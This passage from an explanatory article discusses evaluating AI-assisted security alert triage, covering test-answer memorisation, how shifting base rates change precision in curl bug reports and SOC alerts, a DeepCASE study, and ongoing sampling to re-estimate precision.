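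The paper concludes that memorised answers had little influence, because the models ranked in the same order on new material. But both older models did worse on that material, which could be because they had memorised some of the older answers or because the new questions were harder. The check did not cover the alerts that GPT-5 judged without error. Searching a company's private code avoids most of the memorisation problem, since a model can't have read about a flaw that nobody has found.

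### When the base rate changes

Even a careful measurement of precision goes out of date when the share of genuine items changes. The share of reports sent to curl that were genuine fell from about 15% to about 5% and then recovered, within about two years. A check with a constant likelihood ratio of 6 would have had a precision of 51% at first, 24% at the low point and 51% again afterwards.

Changes in the base rate can be far larger inside a SOC. When Teuwen and colleagues switched off noisy rules, as SOCs routinely do, they removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts. If all 616 attack alerts remained, the share of real alerts rose from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 160. For a check with a likelihood ratio of 20, precision would rise from 0.05% to 11% with no improvement in the check.

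If the tool's error rates stayed the same, a team could put the new base rate into the formula and skip the new trial, but those rates may change. Teuwen and colleagues tested DeepCASE, a system that groups similar sequences of alerts and applies an analyst's label to each group. After they removed the noisy rules, it did better and fewer harmless alerts reached analysts. They attributed the difference mostly to the balance between real and irrelevant alerts, and less to the amount or variety of data. They tested one system at one SOC and had copied some of the test attacks into the training data, so the comparison with and without noisy rules is more reliable than the scores themselves.

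A team can watch for such changes by continually reviewing a small random sample of the tool's reports. Reviewing 25 a week would give a new estimate of precision, to within about 10 percentage points, every four weeks.
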